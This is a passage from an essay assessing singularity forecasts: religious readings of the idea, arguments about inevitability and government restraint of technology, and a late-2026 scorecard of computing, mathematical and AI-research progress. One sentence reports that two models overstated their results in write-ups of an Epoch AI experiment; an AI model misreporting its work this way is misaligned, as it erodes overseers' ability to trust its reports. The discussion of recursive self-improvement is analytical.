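Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil worked in or near the computer industry, where doubling times were shrinking, and they correctly reported what they saw there. Kurzweil was wrong to apply that industry's pace to technology in general. Vinge's argument is less affected because, like Good's, it depends only on computers continuing to improve, not on past acceleration.

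## Was the singularity a religious hope, or a claim that technology cannot be stopped?

Some critics set the growth curves aside and asked why people found the singularity so convincing. One answer was that it retold the Christian story of the end of the world, with an imminent date, a transformed humanity and release from death. Another was that its supporters believed in technological determinism, the view that technology advances by its own logic whatever people choose.

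### The rapture of the nerds

In American evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up from the earth and leaves everyone else behind. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase and describes it as dismissive and ironic. But MacLeod may have picked it up elsewhere, as the novelist Charles Stross recalled him saying in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012). The Extropians had a similar joke, "the technorapture", according to Red Herring (1999).

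The novelist Cory Doctorow used the phrase in a 2007 column for Locus, where he described the singularity as what happens when "we have so much progress that we run out of progress". He and Stross later used the phrase as the title of a novel. Doctorow said the book expressed ambivalence more than contempt, and that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters.

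People inside the debate also made the comparison to religion seriously. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". He wrote that people had long sought a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and that in the past century some had sought it through knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians placed such hopes in their theories, as later enthusiasts did in nuclear power, space colonies and encryption. Brin noticed that these hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which tends to treat nerds unkindly.

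He nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that humanity needed to become wiser quickly to survive the rapid spread of weapons of mass destruction. That is a good reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely.

In the same discussion, Damien Broderick quoted Anders Sandberg's warning about the "Transcension", a version of the idea in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg thought this version the most dangerous. He said discussions of it tended to stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything afterwards, "ending all further inquiry" as believers do when they appeal to the will of God. He also thought it encouraged people to see the singularity as destiny, which left many of them feeling helpless.

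### What scholars compared

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western enthusiasm for machines continued a thousand-year-old religious tradition. Two beliefs had driven that tradition from early on: that the apocalypse was near, and that growing knowledge would help people recover what they had lost in Eden. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Noble meant this argument "literally and historically". In his chapter on artificial intelligence, "The Immortal Mind", he found a longing for godlike, disembodied intelligence in researchers from George Boole to Hillis and Moravec.

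Moravec fits the religious reading well, since he hoped to copy human minds into machines. But a person's motive for making an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. Hillis based his case for accelerating change on chip design and simulated evolution, and it would be just as strong if he had no wish to live longer.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, compared ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation with the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil.

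| Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | The body makes minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Evolution will soon overcome the body's limits |
| A new kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines |
| Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines |
| Resurrection of the dead | Simulations that bring back the dead |

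*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that the Christian and technological stories both have two stages. In the Christian story, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God makes a new world. In the technological one, machines create a paradise on Earth before they replace biological life.

Some of the parallels are loose. The first and third rows would fit many political programmes, since anyone who hopes for a better world thinks something is wrong with this one. Raising the dead is a far more specific promise, and hardly any other technical forecast includes it. The comparison also fits Vinge less well than Moravec and Kurzweil, because Vinge thought the singularity might exterminate humanity and promised nobody a place in the new world.

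Geraci argued that these beliefs not only resembled religious ones but came from the religious culture of the West. He contrasted the West with Japan, where followers of Shinto see sacred power in man-made objects as well as natural ones, and where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. He concluded that a culture can combine religion and robotics without expecting an apocalypse.

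*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) complicates this explanation. Hughes, who ran a transhumanist institute, points to a Buddhist text that foretells a kingdom without war or want, whose people live for 80,000 years. If Buddhists also imagined a perfect society whose people lived enormously long lives, Kurzweil need not have taken the combination from Revelation. Hughes also traces the hope of conquering death through Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, though he notes that scholars have long regarded the Enlightenment idea of progress as Christian belief in secular form.

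In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with the American evangelical Hal Lindsey. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Lindsey suggested that the events of the end times could take place within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men expected the universe to change within a generation, in distinct stages that people could know in advance. But Lindsey thought that technology magnified human failings and that only God could rescue the world, whereas Kurzweil expected technology to bring about this change and something like a god to appear at the end.

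Cole-Turner also writes that when a predicted date passes, people lose confidence in that prediction but may keep the wider faith and revise the timetable, as early Christians did when the dead did not rise within a few decades.

Forecasters revise their figures too, sometimes with good reason. When Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's power but kept his date, a sceptic might have suspected that he was protecting the date. But readers could check his published figures in a way that they could not check Lindsey's reading of prophecy.

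### Can a forecast be true if it sounds like a prophecy?

A forecast can resemble religious prophecy and still be correct. Astronomers, for example, predict that the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, much as Revelation predicts the end of the world. Geraci deliberately left open whether Moravec and Kurzweil were right. He wanted readers to notice the religious promises in popular science books because such books influence which research governments and companies pay for.

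Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* concluded that the singularity was faith without evidence. The essay cited the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of human-level intelligence in three to eight years. These failed predictions are good evidence that researchers had been overconfident. The essay also argued that engineers were building only specialised systems and making no progress towards general ones. That was no longer true by the mid-2020s, when a single program could hold a conversation, write software and solve mathematical problems. Both points are arguments about evidence, and the comparison with religion adds nothing to either.

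Hughes reports that most singularity enthusiasts angrily reject the comparison with religion. He quotes a list of differences from Wikipedia, which he presumes an enthusiast wrote. According to the list, people cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, and unbelievers suffer no revenge. The last difference is less comforting in light of Moravec's *Robot* (1999), in which any being that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Hughes compares this to damnation for late adopters, although Moravec was describing competition, not punishment.

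Wishful thinking is a more serious worry, because it can distort a forecast whether or not the forecaster is religious. Kevin Kelly of Wired, quoted in the online discussion with Doctorow and colleagues, said that people who predict utopia always expect it "before they die". Vinge would have been 85 or 86 in 2030, his latest date, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. I. J. Good, born in 1916, also chose dates he could hope to see. But he thought the machines might exterminate humanity, so hope probably doesn't fully explain the dates.

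In his 1998 reply to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he had taken up the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He thought that any researcher who denied having a bias was at least self-deceiving. When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge wanted to agree, and took that wish as a reason to be careful. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true. He added that such a pairing is sometimes correct, and that people should check their scenarios against events as they happen.

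### Was it bound to happen?

Hughes connects the two criticisms. Many religious believers think that history follows God's plan whatever people do, and he finds that most singularity enthusiasts similarly think innovation will continue whatever people do. Kurzweil, for example, argued that his trends had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Their persistence is good evidence that computing can survive a disaster, but none of those events was an attempt to stop computing. During the Second World War, governments paid for some of the first electronic computers.

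Fisher and Severini trace the claim of inevitability to Vinge's 1983 column in Omni. He was more certain that the singularity would come than about how it would happen, and he called the process "not important". By 1993 he based the claim on accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and competition. Kurzweil extended his law of accelerating returns to the whole history of the universe and called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Fisher and Severini contrast this certainty with the view of Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a singularity would require present trends to continue and superintelligence to be possible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

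Their account of Vinge fits his 1983 column better than his later work. By 1993 he claimed only that the singularity would happen if it were possible, and in 1998 he told Bostrom that he liked to think of it as one possible scenario.

Fisher and Severini object that predicting the future from a historical curve requires assuming that history follows one. They make the same complaint about some sceptics. Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it later reached about 92 per cent. Fisher and Severini suggest asking instead whether innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks they have to overcome. Progress accelerates if they do and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster. Economists have found some evidence of the second pattern, since a lagging industry can hold back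 others that depend on it, and by one estimate research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Fisher and Severini also doubt that polling experts avoids the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom based his timing on surveys instead of growth curves. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, so many may already have shared the assumptions of Vinge and Kurzweil. The suspicion is plausible, but Fisher and Severini do not show how many respondents had taken their dates from either man.

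Their most practical warning is that believing a technology is inevitable can make it so. A company that thinks somebody will certainly build a superhuman machine has a reason to build it first. How much the belief matters depends on what the competitors want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, regardless of what its rival does, so both build even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, building is the better choice only if the rival builds too, so a false belief that the rival cannot be stopped is enough to start a race that trust would have prevented. For competitors who agreed with Vinge that nobody could use a superhuman machine as a tool, the last step towards building one would be an assurance game.

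### Technologies that governments held back

Vinge argued that banning a useful technology merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Governments have tried to restrain many technologies, with mixed results.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned it for five years | Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in 1911 |
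| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty allowed only five states to keep them | Nine states had them in 2025; South Africa dismantled its six bombs |
| Biological weapons | The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971 | Britain, France and the Soviet Union built their own |
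| CFCs, gases that destroy ozone | Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, and later to end production | Production almost ceased |
| Human cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after scientists announced a cloned sheep in 1997 | No confirmed birth in the next 25 years |

Supporters of the American supersonic airliner assumed, like Vinge, that each technological advance benefits whoever makes it, and they warned that the United States would fall behind without the plane. The country did fall behind, but Concorde sold so badly that Europe gained little from its lead.

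Governments ended nearly all production of CFCs even though the chemicals were profitable, which is evidence against Vinge's other assumption, that no authority can make all the competitors stop. It helped that manufacturers had substitutes to sell, that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and that scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

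The history of biological weapons partly supports Vinge, because the Soviet Union went on developing them after promising to stop. But the United States did not restart its own offensive programme even when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, so a rival's progress does not always force a race.

Governments have also restrained one use of a technology while allowing others. Many countries run nuclear power stations under inspection and have no bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer had them even half a century later. But the inspections have limits. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

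Computing is harder to restrict than nuclear technology because inspectors can count and weigh nuclear fuel, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can make another. People also wanted each stage on Vinge's path, such as better design software or a faster network, for ordinary reasons. A government that wanted to ban only the last stage would have to recognise it in a long series of useful improvements.

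Most of the restraints in the table also came after somebody had built the technology. That would be too late for a machine that could set off a runaway, because one builder would be enough. Human cloning is a closer precedent, since the bans came before anyone had done it, but few people had much to gain from it. Gene editing is a less reassuring one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should yet try this. A court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the girls had been born.

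Vinge could reply that restraint only delays an inevitable singularity. No delay could refute his claim that the singularity will come if it can, because that claim has no deadline. But he also forecast when it would come, and a successful pause of a few decades would have made that forecast wrong.

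## How had the forecasts fared by December 2026?

By December 2026, forecasters had done much better on computing power than on intelligence. Every date before 2026 that they had set for superhuman intelligence had passed without it. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was still ahead, as was 2030, the latest date Vinge gave in 1993.

### Computing power

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer runs at ten trillion operations a second before 2010 | Came true in 2003 |
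| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 computer does the same by 2030 | Came true in about 2017 |
| Majority at the 1992 workshop | Computers match the brain between 2002 and 2032 | The largest did in 2005 on Moravec's later estimate of the brain, or 2013 on Kurzweil's |
| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer runs at 100 trillion instructions a second in about 2030 | Very nearly true by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys 20,000 trillion calculations a second in 2023 | Failed |
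| Kurzweil | $1,000 buys a thousand times the brain's power by 2029 | Not yet due, but almost certain to fail |

Moravec's forecasts did best. In late 2003 engineers at Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a $5.2 million supercomputer that passed ten trillion operations a second. By 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast, though with less precise arithmetic. His higher estimate of 1998 held up too. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs 105 trillion operations a second, for $1,999, or about $1,025 in 1998 dollars. That price didn't include the rest of the computer, but Moravec had allowed five more years.

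Kurzweil put the brain's power 200 times higher and chose an earlier date. In 2023 the best graphics card at his price performed 83 trillion operations a second, about a 240th of his figure. Even allowing for the hundredfold saving he expected from specialised circuits, the card reached less than half of what he forecast, and a graphics card is already a specialised circuit. Meeting his 2029 forecast would take a card about 6,000 times as fast as the RTX 5090, even using the highest speed Nvidia advertises, which is for low-precision arithmetic.

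On Kurzweil's curve, computing per dollar should have been doubling every eleven months by this time. Between October 2022 and January 2025, however, Nvidia's top gaming card improved by less than 2 per cent in ordinary arithmetic per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. Low-precision arithmetic, which is often good enough for neural networks, doubled per dollar over the same period, partly because Nvidia reduced the precision further.

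Vinge had said that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that no singularity was coming. Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, did almost stop rising in about 2004. The cause was heat, whereas Vinge had expected any levelling-off to come from engineers' failure to automate design. Manufacturers responded by putting many processors on each chip, much as Hillis had put many in one machine. Total computing power kept growing, and companies that wanted more of it than cheaper chips alone could provide bought more chips.

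### Machine intelligence

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain between about 1972 and 1989 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | The whole transformation in 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Probably an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet due |
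| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman artificial intelligence by about 2033 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots that do simple household chores by 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots with human intellectual abilities in 2040 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky, about 2000 | A target of 2005 for the singularity | Failed |
| Kurzweil | A computer that can do everything a human being can by 2029 | Not yet due |
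| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

Vinge's abstract contains a second, stricter forecast, that within thirty years, by March 2023, people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model two weeks before that deadline. GPT-4 was not superhuman, but nobody can say whether people already had the means to build a system that was.

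Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test may be settled next. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. The judges picked one program, GPT-4.5, as the person in 73 per cent of its conversations. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a harder test, in which each judge interviews each contestant for two hours.

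Mathematics provides the best evidence that machines were passing people at difficult intellectual work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, followed in November, also produced with AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade.

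I. J. Good's definition, however, requires a machine to far surpass people in *all* intellectual activities. METR, which tests AI models, asked several of them to design new tests for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Proofs can be checked automatically, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result, but nobody has a similar way to mark a research plan. Vinge's phrase "greater than human intelligence" is vaguer, but if excelling at one kind of thinking were enough, Deep Blue's chess would have satisfied it in 1997.

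### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

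The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Vinge had also set a stricter standard in 1998, which required persistent unemployment and "not just job slots moving to new sectors". The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere look more like the shift between sectors that he excluded. This symptom had therefore partly appeared by December 2026, but its cause was in doubt.

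He also predicted that other creative workers would face the science-fiction writers' dilemma, and mathematicians did in 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70 per cent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major problems but said that the real goal was understanding.

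The idea of the singularity has become commonplace, as Vinge said it would. In July 2026 Altman remarked that people were now in the singularity, and eleven days later the science blog Mapping Ignorance published a rebuttal, *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). The spread of the idea is the easiest symptom to confirm and the least informative, since a popular idea may be false.

Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers as a research project in intelligence amplification. Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at choosing which program to trust. Chess programs then improved until a human partner could add very little. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs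 for days, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw. The teams' advantage over a machine alone lasted only about a decade. This is a bad sign for Vinge's hope that intelligence amplification would be the easier route to superhuman intelligence, although chess is a narrow game with perfect information, and a human partner may stay useful for longer elsewhere.

Vinge's best prediction, which he framed in 1998 as a test, was that programmers would turn from deterministic engineering to biological methods. By the mid-2020s the most capable systems were neural networks that engineers trained and then had to study from outside, as biologists study an unfamiliar organism. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic titled a long study of one of their models *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Vinge had expected this shift by about 2013, roughly a decade too early.

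Another symptom he named in the same replies was that the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This had only partly appeared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that in mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) for every day of human work. But only a year earlier, Altman had said that Meta was offering his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that the best people were still extremely scarce.

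Vinge's rule for failure, that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, turned out to be nearly right about language models' prediction error but wrong about their abilities. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error in predicting the next word of a text by only about 11 per cent. Yet those small reductions brought large gains in what the models could do, such as writing working programs.

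### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

Hillis said in 1994 that computers were already speeding up their own improvement. Testing this claim for AI requires knowing how much research AI systems can do, how much they do, and whether progress has become faster as a result.

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, mostly in software. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate, which covered 2019 to 2025. The doubling time therefore seems to have shortened, which is acceleration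 in the strict sense.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would understate how long those tasks take, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

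Agents do much worse on the work that researchers give them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. An agent that succeeds about half the time at three-hour tasks has a horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at a success rate of 80 per cent and found that extrapolations from METR's data gave horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite answer, whereas a researcher's request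 often depends on things the researcher knows but has not written down.

The agents' success at OpenAI also varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI added in its September report that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

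The researchers were nevertheless using agents more and more. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

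### Has progress itself become faster?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

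The figure of two is uncertain. METR based its central estimate on an index that combines many benchmark scores, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how staff analysed the data. When they included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the main conclusion.

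Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace that year. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors it might soon reach this point, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's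 early-warning threshold by mid-July.

By contrast, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

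Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than the October figures covered. Both statements could also be true of the same models if research was getting harder and AI contributed a great deal but only kept the pace from falling, as design software did for chips. A measurement is still better evidence than a remark in an interview, so the October finding is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

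In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, but those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI also tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions.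 The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These experiments fit OpenAI's figures. By late 2026 machines were doing a large share of AI research, but people still made most of the judgements about what was worth trying. This satisfies Hillis's claim but not Good's, which requires a machine that designs better than any person.

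### Would the loop run away?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguished between how soon AI would automate its own research and whether progress would then keep accelerating. He thought METR's findings made early automation much more likely but sustained acceleration only moderately more likely. In his account, better models do more research work, but progress keeps accelerating only if that work increases the total research effort and the greater effort produces still better models.

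The second stage could fail for lack of computing power, since researchers need it to run experiments however many agents they have. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the view that this shortage would block any real gain, but the shortage could still appear later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, and adding researchers would not uncover those methods without larger machines.

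In Moravec's equations for the handover from human to machine research, the time left before computer speed becomes infinite depends heavily on METR's uncertain figure for the pace of progress at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributes about 0.7 times as much as people do. Moravec's model reaches that ratio about two and a half years before speed becomes infinite, assuming that people working alone would double computer speed every two years. On the same assumptions, the time left is more than seven years if the pace is 1.1 times the old one, and only eighteen months if it is 2.9 times. Moravec himself considered the model too optimistic, so even the longest of these times may be too short.

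The evidence for a faster loop is weaker in chip design, the example Hillis used. In 2021 Google researchers described a neural network that arranged the parts of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google used the method on several generations of its AI chips. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the work found that older software did as well or better, and the two sides were still arguing years later.

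In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which is much closer to what Hillis had in mind. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer tests the results, and the system breeds new versions from the best. AlphaEvolve found a simpler circuit for a future Google chip and a faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, including the ones it relied on. The faster calculation cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, a gain that would take about ten days at the pace of Moore's law.

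Such gains could add up, but they had not sped up the growth in chip density. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began manufacturing with a new process in late 2025, about three years after the previous generation, and put the gain in density at around 15 per cent. The feedback that appeared in the 2020s came mainly through software, where a new idea requires an experiment but no new factory.

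AI's mathematical results may eventually help too. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. But the theorem applies as the matrices grow without limit, and a method that is faster in that limit can be slower at the sizes engineers use.

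### Were they right for the right reasons?

Neither Vinge nor Hillis described the technology that produced these results, the large language model. It is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then train it on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Vinge's 1993 paper mentions neural nets once, to say that they would benefit from a closer connection with biology.

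Hillis was right that nobody would build a mind one component at a time and that people would come to rely on programs they could not explain. He was wrong about how people would produce those programs. His evolved programs changed at random, and the computer kept the changes that helped. Training a neural network instead involves calculating whether to raise or lower each of its numbers to reduce the error, which is far more efficient when there are billions of numbers. Training on text also gave machines much of the human culture that Hillis thought they would need, without their having to wait to learn it through conversation.

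Vinge thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did, because networks of people and computers would become superhuman together. The internet did prove essential, but mainly because people had filled it with text that companies could use to train their models.

Moravec's reasoning has held up best. He said that researchers lacked computing power more than theory, and that faster machines would let programs learn from examples what programmers had failed to write as rules. But he was wrong to rule out expensive machines because of their cost. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4 because, once it had trained the model, it could run copies for millions of customers.

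Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A computer with the power Moravec attributed to the brain would need more than 6,000 years to do that much work. If his figure is right, computers learn far less efficiently than people do, and matching the brain's speed would not have been enough to match its abilities. A computer with the power Kurzweil attributed to the brain would need about 32 years, which would mean that GPT-4's training used about as much computation as a person's brain does by their early thirties.

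Kurzweil came closest to describing the method. He suggested training large neural networks and letting them read, and he expected computers to understand documents by the second decade of the century, which was only slightly early. But this was a fallback to his main plan, which was to copy the software from scans of the brain. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which they had cut into thousands of slices. It has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many.
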